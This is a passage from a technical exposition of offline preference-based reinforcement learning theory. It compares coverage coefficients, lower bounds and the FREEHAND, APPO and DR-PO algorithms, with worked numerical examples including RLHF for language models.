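or zero if this is negative. The denominator is the error that the comparisons can detect, and the numerator is the error that matters for judging the target policy. C_r is large if some candidate predicts the labels almost as well as r⋆ but badly underrates the target policy.

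C_r is at most √C_tr. The numerator of C_r is the average of e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹) when τ⁰ comes from π_tar and τ¹ from μ. An average is never larger than the root mean square, and drawing τ⁰ from π_tar instead of μ multiplies the mean square by at most C_tr. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with C_r², and so at most in proportion to C_tr.

For linear rewards, C_r is at most

C_lin = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

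where z is the target policy's average features minus the baseline's. This is the square-root factor from the penalty in pessimistic maximum likelihood, with the same matrix Σ. C_lin depends only on the target policy's average features, so the data need not contain the target policy's trajectories at all.

Suppose the return in the 20-step example is a sum of per-step rewards. One feature per step is then enough, equal to 1 for action a and 0 for action b. Each entry of z is 1/2, and Σ is diagonal with entries 1/2, so C_lin is √10, or about 3.2. If the reward class instead contains every function of the whole trajectory, a candidate reward function can be wrong only on the trajectory with twenty a's. C_r is then about 724, close to the upper limit of √C_tr = 1,024. The bound requires roughly 52,000 times as many comparisons as in the additive case, before accounting for the greater complexity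 of the larger class.

### Two worlds that the labels cannot separate

Additive rewards alone do not make C_st sufficient. Consider a problem with one state, two steps and actions a and b. The data contain only the trajectories (a, b) and (b, a), in equal proportions. In world 1, action a has reward 1/2 and action b has reward 0 at each step. In world 2, the rewards are swapped.

| Trajectory | Share of the data | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 |
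|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, b) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (b, a) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (b, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every recorded trajectory has a return of 1/2 in both worlds, so every label is a fair coin toss and no number of labels can distinguish the two worlds. The data contain neither (a, a), the best policy in world 1, nor (b, b), the best policy in world 2. Per-step coverage is still good, with C_st equal to 2, because each action appears in half the data at each step.

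Any policy's returns in the two worlds add up to 1, whereas the best returns add up to 2. The losses therefore add up to 1, and every policy loses at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. Pessimism can't lower this bound. FREEHAND keeps both worlds in its confidence set and returns a policy that plays action a once on average, which loses exactly 1/2 in each world, the smallest worst-case loss any algorithm can achieve.

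A learner that saw the reward of each step would need only one trajectory, because the reward for the first a or b would show which action is rewarded.

### The lower bounds

Theorem 2 of Zhan and colleagues extends this example. It states that for every C > 1 and every H ≥ 2, any algorithm faces some problem with per-step rewards and C_st ≤ C on which its expected sub-optimality is at least a constant times

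min(C − 1, 1).

The number of comparisons does not appear in this expression, so more data do not help. For C ≥ 2, the proof uses two worlds like those in the table, with rewards only in the last two steps and unequal shares for the two recorded trajectories. For C between 1 and 2, it adds a second starting state in which the data show the best behaviour. At C = 1.2, 20% of episodes start in the ambiguous state, and the proof gives an expected loss of at least 0.1 on returns of up to 2. This loss can therefore remain even when the data closely match the target policy at every step.

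Theorem 3 concerns trajectory coverage. If C_tr ≤ C, the expected sub-optimality on the hardest problem is at least a constant times

min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/M)).

FREEHAND's bound has nearly the same dependence on C_tr and M, so no algorithm can improve much on that dependence in the worst case. In the hard problem for C ≥ 2, each trajectory in the data is all a's with probability 1/C and all b's otherwise. The learner has to find out which of the two is slightly better, but most pairs compare identical trajectories. At C = 100, only about 2% of the labels are informative.

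C_st also equals C in that hard problem. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't show that a problem with C_st = 2 and a C_tr of a million needs close to a million comparisons, and the 20-step example with additive rewards shows that it may not. The case against per-step coverage rests on Theorem 2, where the data are unusual because the second action is always the opposite of the first.

Kang and Oh likewise assume bounded trajectory concentrability for their game, which does without a confidence set.

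### When per-step coverage is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They compare outcome supervision, where the learner sees one total score per trajectory, with process supervision, where it sees a score for every step. They argue that under standard coverage assumptions, outcome supervision is statistically no harder, up to factors polynomial in the horizon H.

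Their method fits a per-step reward function to the total scores by least squares, fills in the missing step rewards with it, and then runs any offline algorithm that expects step rewards. With n trajectories, returns between 0 and 1 and a finite reward class 𝓡 that contains r⋆, the error in any policy's estimated value is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C_st · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

where C_st is the per-step coefficient of that policy.

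Errors at different steps can cancel. A fitted function might overrate the first half of every recorded trajectory and underrate the second half by the same amount. It would then fit the totals perfectly but give the wrong value for a policy that combines the halves differently. The proof rules out this kind of cancellation.

1. Take a state s that the data visit often. Given that the trajectory passes through s, the error before s and the error after s are independent.
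2. Two independent quantities can have a sum that is always close to zero only if each is nearly constant. The error accumulated before s must therefore be close to some fixed number c(s), and the error after s close to −c(s).
3. States without this property are rare in the data. The target policy visits them at most C_st times as often, so they are rare there too.
4. Between two good states s and s′, the error of a single step is close to c(s′) − c(s). Along a trajectory these differences cancel, apart from small remainders that add up over H steps.

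Step 1 of the proof holds only if μ is a Markov policy, one that chooses each action from the current state and time step alone. The policy behind the two-world data is not Markov, because every first action leads to the same state, yet the second action depends on the first. Suppose world 1 is true but the fitted function is the reward of world 2. Its error is +1/2 for each a and −1/2 for each b, so the two errors cancel in every recorded trajectory. Step 2 of the proof rules out this pattern when the actions are chosen independently.

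Suppose the behaviour policy tossed a separate fair coin at each step instead. C_st would still be 2, but a quarter of the trajectories would be (a, a) and a quarter (b, b). The two returns would differ in 5/8 of all pairs. People comparing (a, a) with (b, b) would prefer (a, a) about 73% of the time in world 1 and 27% of the time in world 2, so a modest number of labels would be enough to distinguish the two worlds.

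The two results therefore do not conflict. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories as data, while Jia and colleagues require a Markov behaviour policy and additive rewards. Both requirements matter:

| | Markov behaviour policy | Correlated actions in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards | C_st suffices, up to powers of H | C_st can fail with unlimited data |
| Rewards for whole trajectories | C_st does not suffice | C_st does not suffice |

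The lower left entry follows from the 20-step example. If the reward is a bonus for playing action a 20 times in a row, about one recorded trajectory in a million contains any evidence of it.

Real datasets can easily break the Markov requirement. If one demonstrator always plays (a, b) and another always plays (b, a), each follows a Markov policy, but pooling their recordings produces the two-world data. Adding the first action to the state would restore the Markov property, but the target policy would then play a in the state "a came first", where no demonstrator does, so C_st would become infinite.

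### Does this extend to preferences?

Theorem 4 of Jia and colleagues replaces least squares with the maximum-likelihood reward under the Bradley-Terry model and bounds the error in the estimated difference in return between any two policies. The coverage term and the factor H^(3/2) stay the same, but the bound gains a factor of R · e^(2R) when returns lie between 0 and R. At R = 5 this factor is about 110,000, compared with a κ of about 150 in FREEHAND's bound. The result removes a possible exponential dependence on the horizon but worsens the dependence on the range of returns.

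This theorem also needs broader coverage. The learner fits r̂ first and then picks the best policy for it. That policy isn't known in advance, so C_st must be bounded for every policy that training could return. For total scores, an appendix of the paper uses pessimism so that the bound is needed only for the optimal policy.

For preferences, one can combine the two papers by applying the lemma behind the four steps above to C_r. Subtracting from e its average under μ, spread evenly over the H steps, changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of C_r. The lemma then bounds C_r by at most order √(H³ · C_st) when rewards are additive and μ is Markov. FREEHAND's guarantee therefore needs only per-step coverage of the target policy, and the number of comparisons scales with H³ · C_st instead of C_tr.

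The exponential saving appears only for long episodes, because the proof of the lemma has a constant of 7,425. With C_st = 2 and H = 20, the factor 7,425 · H³ · C_st is about 119 million, compared with about one million for C_tr. For the coin-tossing policy, the factor is smaller than C_tr only when episodes have at least 29 steps. The constant is probably very loose, since the exact value of C_r² in the 20-step example is 10.

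An online learner can avoid the correlation problem by choosing its own trajectories. For every h, the algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* runs its current policy for the first h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy. Its sample complexity grows as C_cov · H³/ε², where the coverability C_cov is the smallest value of C_st that a single data distribution could guarantee for all policies under consideration. The result extends to Bradley-Terry preferences.

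But the same paper gives a two-step problem with known dynamics in which the reward is a fixed nonlinear function of a linear combination of d features. Learning from step rewards takes about d²/ε² episodes, whereas learning from total scores takes a number exponential in d. The equivalence between the two kinds of feedback therefore concerns coverage, and an algorithm that exploits a special form of the step reward can still lose that advantage when it sees only totals.

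### Comparing single actions

Labels on single actions avoid the cancellation. In FREEHAND-action, the method for such labels, preferences depend on the return each action leads to if the agent acts optimally afterwards. In world 1, a is better than b by 1/2 at both steps, so people choose it about 62% of the time, compared with about 38% in world 2. The worlds can therefore be distinguished even if the data don't include (a, a).

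The coverage coefficient for this setting, C_act, compares squared errors in the estimated advantage of one action over another. It is at most the product of three factors:

- the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the data;
- one over the smallest probability that the first action in a pair is the optimal one;
- one over the number of actions times the smallest probability of any action being the second in a pair.

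If the states in the data have the same distribution as under the optimal policy and both actions are sampled uniformly, the product equals the number of actions. In the 20-step example, C_act is therefore at most 2.

The method uses no pessimism, so it needs another way to control mistakes. Zhan and colleagues assume a soft margin: for each action, the chance that the optimal policy reaches a state where that action is worse than the best one, but by less than α, is at most (α/α₀)^β. A larger β means fewer near-ties. With N comparisons for each step, Theorem 5 bounds the sub-optimality by a problem-dependent constant times

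(κ_A² · C_act · log(H · N_A/δ) / N)^(β/(β+2)),

where N_A is the bracketing number of the class of advantage functions. The constant includes the factor H times the number of actions.

| β | Comparisons needed for error ε grow as | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε³ | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |
| Infinite (a fixed minimum gap) | 1/ε | 2 times as many |

So the method can beat the usual 1/ε² rate, but with many near-ties it is slower.

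κ_A is also often much smaller than κ. It depends on how much a single action can change the return, instead of on the whole range of returns. If 20 steps each pay up to 1 and one action affects only its own reward, κ_A is about 5.1, while κ is about 485 million.

However, the labels are harder to give, and the guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, whereas FREEHAND's guarantee applies to any target policy that the data cover.

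### Long responses from language models

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, H is 1 and C_st equals C_tr. Treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an action does not make C_st much smaller than C_tr, because the state is then the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the last state contains nearly the whole trajectory. Jia and colleagues note that their per-step coefficient essentially reduces to trajectory concentrability in this case. Their improvement applies to problems where many histories lead to the same state, as in robotics.

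Token-level comparisons have the same problem through the first factor of C_act, because the data would have to contain the long prefixes that the optimal policy generates.

Small differences per token compound quickly. If the target policy makes every token in a 500-token response 1% more likely than the reference model does, the whole response is about 145 times as likely. At 5% per token, the ratio is about 39 billion.

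However, C_tr is only an upper limit on the difficulty. If the reward depends on a single feature of the response, and the target policy's average for that feature is two standard deviations above the reference model's, C_lin is about 1.4 regardless of response length. This guarantee relies heavily on realizability. If people also care about something the feature misses, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the coefficient is small.

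A Kullback-Leibler penalty also limits C_tr if the target is the best policy for the penalised objective. With penalty weight β (unrelated to the margin exponent above), that policy's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times e^(r/β). If scores lie between 0 and R, the policy's probability is at most e^(R/β) times the reference model's, again at any response length. With R = 5, this factor is about 148 for β = 1 and 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.1. A heavier penalty makes the target easier to cover but keeps it closer to the reference model, which can lower its return.

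## Replacing the confidence set with a penalty

In FREEHAND, the reward player must choose a function from the confidence set. This constraint makes the inner minimisation awkward for neural networks, so Kang and Oh remove it. Their reward player can choose any function in the reward class, but incurs a penalty for moving away from the maximum-likelihood reward r̂.

Let Δ(π, r) = J(π, r) − J(μ, r) again be the advantage of policy π over the behaviour policy under the reward function r. For a given π, the reward player picks the function r^π that minimises

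Δ(π, r) + λ · D(r, r̂),

where D(r, r̂) ≥ 0 measures distance and λ is a weight that the designer sets. The policy player moves first and picks the policy that maximises Δ(π, r^π). Only the reward player pays the penalty, so this is a Stackelberg game but not a zero-sum one.

The inner problem is now an ordinary training problem with a two-term loss, so we can apply gradient methods to it without checking at every step whether r is still in the confidence set.

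The penalised game differs from the constrained game because it uses a single weight λ for all policies. In convex problems, one can replace a constraint with a penalty that has the right weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, but that weight differs between policies and changes with the amount of data. The penalised game therefore needs its own guarantee, and whether it has one depends on the choice of D.

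### Origins in learning from observed rewards

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning in which the learner sees the reward of every step but may have no data on much of what a new policy π would do. The learner does not know the policy's Q-function, Q^π(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. By the Bellman equation, Q^π(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state under π. The Bellman error of a candidate function measures how badly it violates this equation.

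Many methods subtract an uncertainty penalty at every state-action pair, which makes the estimate too low everywhere. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep all candidate functions with a small Bellman error on the data, and rate a policy by the lowest value that any of them gives to the initial state. The function that attains this minimum may overestimate some states, because the estimate only has to be low on average over the policy's behaviour. Separate penalties for each trajectory assume that all the errors are at their worst at once, and this method avoids that assumption. With linear functions of d features and a small set of actions, it reduces the amount of data needed by a factor of order d.

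FREEHAND's minimum over whole reward functions is the same kind of estimate. Yang and colleagues also describe this method as a backbone algorithm for *OPRIDE*.

With n recorded transitions, the error of the constrained version falls as n^(−1/2), but finding the policy with the best lower estimate is intractable in general. Xie and colleagues therefore add a second algorithm, PSPI, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on the Bellman error and updates the policy by exponential weights. Its error bound falls only as n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data instead of 4. The slower rate may come partly from the proof, which has to cover every policy the updates could produce, a set that grows with the number of rounds. For linear functions this set stays small, and the rate improves to n^(−1/3).

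In PSPI, the second player minimises the policy's value. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATAC, in which the second player instead minimises the policy's advantage over the behaviour policy, an approach called relative pessimism.

Relative pessimism gives a guarantee for any penalty weight β ≥ 0. The true Q-function has no Bellman error, so the second player can choose it without penalty, and the advantage of π computed from it is the true one. The second player's minimum therefore never exceeds the true advantage. As with FREEHAND, the behaviour policy has zero advantage over itself, so the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. With N recorded transitions, this holds up to an error that vanishes as N grows, provided β grows more slowly than N.

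With β proportional to N^(2/3), the theorem guarantees that the learned policy does as well as the best policy that the data cover, up to an error of order N^(−1/3). Cheng and colleagues note that a constrained version would reduce the error to order N^(−1/2), but they consider it impractical to implement.

In a simulated hopping-robot task, ATAC improved on the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, whereas absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range. The guarantee did not hold on every dataset. In a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the policy behind the human recordings scored 207.8 and ATAC's best checkpoint scored 79.3. The proof assumes that the policy class contains the behaviour policy, which is hard to ensure when the data come from people.

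For preferences, the guarantee relative to the data becomes slightly weaker. The reward player can't choose the true reward for free, because r⋆ differs from r̂. The same argument then gives

Δ(π̂, r⋆) ≥ −λ · D(r⋆, r̂).

FREEHAND guarantees that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy. In the penalised game, the learned policy can be worse by up to λ times the error in r̂, though this error shrinks as labels accumulate.

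### Why the penalty is an absolute difference

Kang and Oh use the trajectory-pair ℓ1 loss:

D(r, r̂) = average over τ⁰ and τ¹ from μ of |(r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)) − (r̂(τ⁰) − r̂(τ¹))|.

The penalty measures how much r and r̂ disagree about the difference between two returns, so the constant that comparisons cannot determine cancels. Preference labels affect the penalty only through r̂, so given r̂, the learner can estimate the penalty from unlabelled trajectories.

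Kang and Oh decide against a likelihood penalty, which would measure how much worse r fits the labels than r̂ does. Although the likelihood already defines FREEHAND's confidence set, they reject it as a penalty because the game has no multiplier that adjusts to the likelihood constraint.

A one-step example shows the difficulty. Suppose a language model has three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Share of the data | Fitted reward r̂ |
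|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 3 |

The behaviour policy's value under r̂ is 1.5, so a policy that always answers C has an advantage of 1.5. If the reward player lowers C's reward by x and leaves the other rewards unchanged, the advantage falls by only 0.9x, because the behaviour policy answers C a tenth of the time and its value falls by 0.1x.

With a likelihood penalty of weight w, the penalty for this change is about 0.012 · w · x² when x is small. The reward player's gain is linear in x, so it exceeds the quadratic penalty for small enough x, and the player always makes some change. At w = 100 it lowers C's reward by about 0.33, even if r̂ is exactly right. More labels don't help, because the average log-likelihood converges to a fixed function of r and the minimum stays where it is. A better-covered response that is slightly worse than C can therefore keep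 beating C no matter how many labels are collected.

The weight w would have to grow with the number of labelled pairs, M. If w is proportional to √M, the reward player's shift shrinks as 1/√M. The likelihood gap between r̂ and r⋆ is of order 1/M, so the penalty for choosing r⋆ is also of order 1/√M. ATAC's penalty is a squared error too, and its β must also grow with N.

With the ℓ1 loss, a fixed weight can work. Exactly one of the two responses is C in 18% of pairs, so lowering its reward by x costs 0.18 · λ · x. Gain and cost are both proportional to x, and the reward player moves only if 0.9 is more than 0.18λ, which means λ below 5. For a response with data share p, the gain is (1 − p)x and the cost is 2λp(1 − p)x. Lowering its reward therefore pays when

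p < 1/(2λ).

Above this share, the reward player leaves the response's reward at its fitted value; below it, the player lowers the reward as far as the reward class allows.

### What λ controls

A policy can also randomise. If it plays C with probability q, lowering C's reward by x reduces the advantage by (q − p)x, and the reward player holds back as long as

q ≤ p + 2λp(1 − p).

The same limit applies to any group of responses, with p as the group's total share of the data. λ therefore caps how much more often a response or group can appear in the policy's output than in the data. For a rare response, the cap is about 1 + 2λ times its share of the data.

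If the reward player can give each response any reward between 0 and 4, the policy player loses far more than it gains by exceeding a limit, so it stays within the limits.

| λ | Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Advantage under r̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36%, 45%, 19% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0%, 54%, 46% | 0.96 |
| Above 5 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 1.5 |

At λ = 0 the reward player ignores r̂ and the policy can only imitate the data. At λ = 2 the policy still can't always give the best response, because the reward player would then give C a low reward. If r̂ is exactly right, the resulting loss is 0.54, and collecting more labels does not reduce it.

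FREEHAND's confidence set shrinks as informative labels are added, whereas the ℓ1 penalty depends on a response's share of the data, not its number of comparisons. A response with four comparisons therefore receives the same penalty as one with 4,000 if their shares are equal, so λ has to suit both.

Making λ very large causes the opposite problem. Suppose a fourth response D has a share of 0.1% and a true reward of 0, but a fitted reward of 4. At λ = 6 the policy can play D only about 1.3% of the time, so the error does little damage. Once λ exceeds 500, the reward player never lowers D's reward. The game then reduces to maximising r̂, and the policy always plays D.

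### How APPO-rollout plays the game

Kang and Oh call their method adversarial preference-based policy optimization (APPO). Its simpler version, APPO-rollout, assumes that the dynamics are known or that the learner can run its policies in the environment without collecting new labels. For a language model, running a policy only means generating responses.

1. Fit r̂ to the M labelled pairs, and start from a policy π₁ that chooses all actions with equal probability.
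2. In round t, run the current policy π_t for K₁ episodes.
3. Choose the reward function r_t that minimises the average return of these episodes, minus the average return of the recorded trajectories, plus λ times the ℓ1 loss on N unlabelled pairs.
4. Estimate the Q-function of π_t under r_t, and call the estimate Q̄_t.
5. Multiply each probability π_t(a | s) by exp(η · Q̄_t(s, a)) and rescale so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The result is π_{t+1}.
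6. After T rounds, return the mixture of π₁ to π_T. It picks one of these policies at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end.

For step 4, the learner runs K₂ further episodes for each step h. It follows μ before step h, chooses the action at step h from μ or π_t with equal probability, and then follows π_t. It then uses least squares to predict the rewards from step h onwards, given the state and action at step h. The paper's pseudocode passes r̂ to this subroutine, but the proof requires r_t because that is the current reward function.

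Step 5 is a no-regret update. To see why its regret is small, fix one state and let π_tar be the target policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of π_t from π_tar in that state starts at no more than log |𝒜|, where |𝒜| is the number of actions. In each round it falls by at least

η · (average of Q̄_t under π_tar − average of Q̄_t under π_t) − η²R²/8.

The divergence can't fall below zero, so the sum of the gaps over all rounds is at most (log |𝒜|)/η + ηR²T/8. This bound holds in every state, so it also holds on average over the states that π_tar visits, even though the algorithm doesn't know which states those are.

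The difference between the values of π_tar and π_t under r_t equals the sum of these gaps over the H steps, averaged over the states that π_tar visits. With η = √(2 log |𝒜| / (R²T)) and exact Q-functions, the average regret is therefore at most

R · H · √(log |𝒜| / T).

With 10 steps, four actions and returns of up to 1, getting this below 0.1 takes about 14,000 rounds, which need computation and episodes but no further labels.

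### Proof of the bound

The sub-optimality of the policy in round t is the sum of three terms:

J(π_tar, r⋆) − J(π_t, r⋆) = Fit + Game + Regret,

where

Fit = Δ(π_tar, r⋆ − r̂),

Game = Δ(π_tar, r̂ − r_t) + Δ(π_t, r_t) − Δ(π_t, r⋆),

Regret = J(π_tar, r_t) − J(π_t, r_t).

One can check this by expanding each Δ, since a policy's value is linear in the reward. The paper's appendix gives this decomposition, but some terms are misprinted in the proof sketch in the main text.

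Fit is the error that r̂ makes in comparing the target policy with the baseline. Let ε_r be the root-mean-square error of r̂ in return differences, over pairs from μ. By the standard result for maximum likelihood, ε_r is of order

κ · √(H · log(|𝓡|/δ) / M).

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions for a single step, and the factor H appears because each step can have its own function. As in the bound on C_r, switching τ⁰ from μ to π_tar multiplies the error by at most √C_tr, where C_tr is the trajectory concentrability. Fit is therefore at most √C_tr · ε_r.

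Game needs λ to be large. Write e = r̂ − r_t. Its first part, Δ(π_tar, r̂ − r_t), is the average of e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹) when τ⁰ comes from π_tar and τ¹ from μ. Changing the source of τ⁰ to μ costs a factor of at most C_tr, so

Δ(π_tar, r̂ − r_t) ≤ C_tr · D(r_t, r̂) ≤ λ · D(r_t, r̂).

The second inequality holds only if λ is at least C_tr. Now suppose for the moment that r_t minimises the exact objective. The reward player could also have chosen r⋆, so

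Δ(π_t, r_t) + λ · D(r_t, r̂) ≤ Δ(π_t, r⋆) + λ · D(r⋆, r̂).

Substituting both inequalities into Game cancels the term with D(r_t, r̂) and leaves

Game ≤ λ · D(r⋆, r̂) ≤ λ · ε_r.

The reward player's penalty thus offsets the harm that player does to the target policy. If λ were below C_tr, a term (C_tr − λ) · D(r_t, r̂) would remain. This term need not shrink, because r_t can stay far from r̂ however many labels there are.

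Regret is small on average over the rounds. The value of the returned mixture is the average of the values of π₁ to π_T, so averaging the decomposition gives

J(π_tar, r⋆) − J(π̂, r⋆) ≤ (√C_tr + λ) · ε_r + R · H · √(log |𝒜| / T),

plus the errors from finite samples.

The condition on λ can be weakened to λ ≥ C_tr/2. In pairs from μ, e(τ⁰) − e(τ¹) is as likely to be positive as negative, so its positive part averages exactly half the ℓ1 loss, and only the positive part can hurt the target policy. This agrees with the one-step example, where the policy that always answers C has C_tr = 10 and the reward player stops attacking C at λ = 5.

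The proof doesn't require π_tar to be optimal. A designer doesn't know the optimal policy's C_tr, but any λ gives a guarantee against all policies whose C_tr is at most λ. Raising λ extends the guarantee to policies further from the data but increases the error term λ · ε_r.

The condition λ ≥ C_tr/2 requires a λ of over 500,000 in the 20-step example with coin-tossing data. Kang and Oh note that their analysis still holds if one replaces C_tr with a ratio of reward errors, similar to FREEHAND's C_r. If rewards in that example are additive, the largest such ratio is about 4, so a λ of 4 is enough.

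### Theorem C.2 and its price

Theorem C.2 adds the finite-sample errors. It assumes that the true reward belongs to the reward class, that returns lie between 0 and R, and that C_tr is finite. Estimating Q-functions also requires a class 𝓕 that contains the Q-function of every policy under every candidate reward. With λ slightly above C_tr, the sub-optimality is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times the sum of

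- C_tr · κ · √(H · L/M), from the labels;
- R · √(H · L/K₁), from the episodes that estimate the current policy's return;
- C_tr · R · √(H · L/N), from the unlabelled pairs;
- R · H · √(log |𝒜| / T), from the policy updates;
- R · H · √(C_st · L_F/K₂), from the estimates of the Q-functions.

Here L = log(T|𝓡|/δ), L_F = log(TH|𝓕|/δ), and C_st is the per-step concentrability. The printed theorem has smaller terms for K₁ and N because it omits the factor √H, which the proof needs for the bound to hold for all combinations of H reward functions. It also omits the factor C_tr from the term for N, where λ multiplies the sampling error of the ℓ1 loss. These omissions don't affect the term for the labels.

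The number of labelled pairs needed for an error of ε then grows as

C_tr² · κ² · H · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε².

Kang and Oh describe this as nearly identical to FREEHAND's rate. The two rates depend on κ, H and ε in the same way, but FREEHAND's number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to C_tr. If C_tr is 100, the bound for APPO-rollout can require 100 times as many labels as FREEHAND's.

The ℓ1 loss causes much of this gap. If D were the root-mean-square difference instead of the mean absolute difference, moving from μ to π_tar would introduce a factor of √C_tr, λ would need to be only √C_tr, and the bound would fall to order √C_tr · ε_r. This penalty would still be linear in the size of the error, so a fixed weight would work. It would be less convenient to train with, because the square root applies to an average over the whole dataset, so small batches give biased gradients.

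Besides labels, APPO-rollout needs T · (K₁ + H · K₂) episodes in total. T, K₁ and K₂ each grow as 1/ε², so the total grows as 1/ε⁴, and halving the error takes about 16 times as many episodes. FREEHAND needs none of these episodes if the dynamics are known. In return, APPO-rollout replaces FREEHAND's intractable planning step with a long series of smaller optimisation problems. The theorem assumes that the learner solves each of them exactly, including the search for r_t, which is not convex for neural networks. If that search ends ξ above the minimum in every round, the bound grows by ξ.

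### Doing without an adversary

One can also leave r̂ fixed and rely on staying close to the data. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang and Zhan, 2024) does this for language models, where PbRL is usually called RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its algorithm, DR-PO, fits a reward model and then trains the policy online. It resets the policy to states from the preference data, such as partly written responses, and continues from there instead of always starting from the prompt.

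DR-PO has no second player, so r_t equals r̂ in every round and the Game term becomes

Δ(π_t, r̂ − r⋆).

This is the amount by which r̂ overrates the learned policy. APPO-rollout bounds it through the reward player's choice and the size of λ, but DR-PO needs the data to cover every policy that training might produce. According to Kang and Oh, its number of labelled pairs grows as

(C_tr + C_SFT) · κ² · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²,

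where C_SFT is the largest trajectory ratio between any policy near μ and μ itself. "Near" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The factor H is missing because DR-PO assumes the same reward function at every step.

Which bound is better depends on C_SFT. If C_tr is 100, DR-PO's bound has a factor of 100 + C_SFT where APPO-rollout's has 10,000, so DR-PO's is better when C_SFT is below 9,900. But a small divergence does not ensure a small ratio. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response with probability one in a million and another policy gives it with probability 1%. The divergence is only about 0.08, but the ratio is 10,000. A single rare response whose reward r̂ overestimates can therefore make DR-PO's bound useless, whereas a reward player with a moderate λ would lower that response's reward.

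DR-PO performed well in experiments despite having no adversary. Chang and Zhan tested it on summarisation and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred its outputs to those of PPO, a standard algorithm for maximising a learned reward, and to those of DPO, which trains directly on comparisons. Neither baseline has an adversary either, so the experiments show that resets help but not whether adding a reward player would have improved the results.

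*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) uses a penalty for a different purpose, to reduce a bilevel problem to a single objective. In a bilevel problem, part of the solution must itself solve a second optimisation problem. A Stackelberg game has this form because the leader must plan for the follower's best reply. The method replaces the requirement that the inner solution be optimal with a penalty for falling short of the optimum. Policy-gradient methods can then optimise the combined objective.

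The penalty in APPO-rollout keeps the reward function close to what the labels support, while the penalty of Shen and colleagues keeps one player's choice close to the best reply to the other's. They study the shape of the penalised objective and prove that their algorithms converge, whereas Theorem C.2 assumes convergence for its inner problems. However, their proofs take the objective as given, so if it contains a reward model fitted to too few comparisons, the algorithm can converge to a policy that is poor under r⋆. Their analysis does not give a number of labels that would rule this out.

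## Making the game solvable when the environment's dynamics are unknown

APPO-rollout runs the current policy in the environment in every round to estimate its return and then its Q-function. A learner with a fixed dataset and unknown dynamics can't do this. It could run the policy in a fitted model of the dynamics, but the model's errors add up over an episode, and the policy may reach states that the dataset doesn't cover. FREEHAND-transition guards against this by also searching for the worst plausible dynamics, but the added search makes an already hard problem harder to solve.

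Kang and Oh avoid running the policy. In their main algorithm, APPO, the second player picks a Q-function instead of a reward function, and the learner can score that choice using only recorded trajectories and a one-step model of the dynamics.

### From reward functions to Q-functions

The method rests on two identities. The performance difference lemma states that, for any policy π and reward function r,

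J(π, r) − J(μ, r) = sum over steps h of the average over the data of Q_h(s_h, π) − Q_h(s_h, a_h).

Here Q_h is the Q-function of π under r, a_h is the recorded action, and Q_h(s_h, π) is the average of Q_h(s_h, a) when π chooses the action a. At each recorded state, the lemma compares letting π act with taking the recorded action, assuming that π chooses all later actions in both cases. The left side involves episodes that π would generate, but the right side requires only states and actions that μ has already generated. The learner doesn't need the probabilities with which μ chose its actions.

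The other identity is the Bellman equation, used in reverse. Normally one starts with a reward function and works out the Q-function. But one can also start with any function f and define

r_h(s, a) = f_h(s, a) − average of f_{h+1}(s′, π) over next states s′,

with f_{H+1} = 0. Under this reward function, f is exactly the Q-function of π. Kang and Oh call it the induced reward.

An example episode has two steps and two actions, a and b. From the start state, a leads to state X with probability 3/4 and b leads to X with probability 1/4; otherwise the next state is Y. The agent then picks a or b again. The behaviour policy μ picks a or b with equal probability at each step, and the policy π always picks a.

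| State and action | Reward | Q-function of π |
|---|---|---|
| Start, a | 0 | 3 |
| Start, b | 1 | 2 |
| X, a | 4 | 4 |
| X, b | 0 | 0 |
| Y, a | 0 | 0 |
| Y, b | 2 | 2 |

The expected return is 3 for π and 2 for μ, so π's advantage is 1. The lemma gives the same number from the data. At the start, π's action is worth 3 and the recorded actions are worth 2.5 on average, a difference of 0.5. π's action is then worth 2 more than the recorded average in X and 1 less in Y, and since X and Y appear equally often in the data, this adds another 0.5 on average.

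The second player can now change the Q-function, and we assume that the fitted reward r̂ equals the rewards in the table. This player's objective multiplies the trajectory-pair ℓ1 loss from the previous section by λ, and the last column below gives this loss.

| Change to the Q-function | Rewards that change as a result | Advantage of π | ℓ1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 0 |
| (Start, a) from 3 to 2 | (Start, a) from 0 to −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
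| (X, a) from 4 to 2 | (X, a) from 4 to 2; (Start, a) from 0 to 1.5; (Start, b) from 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
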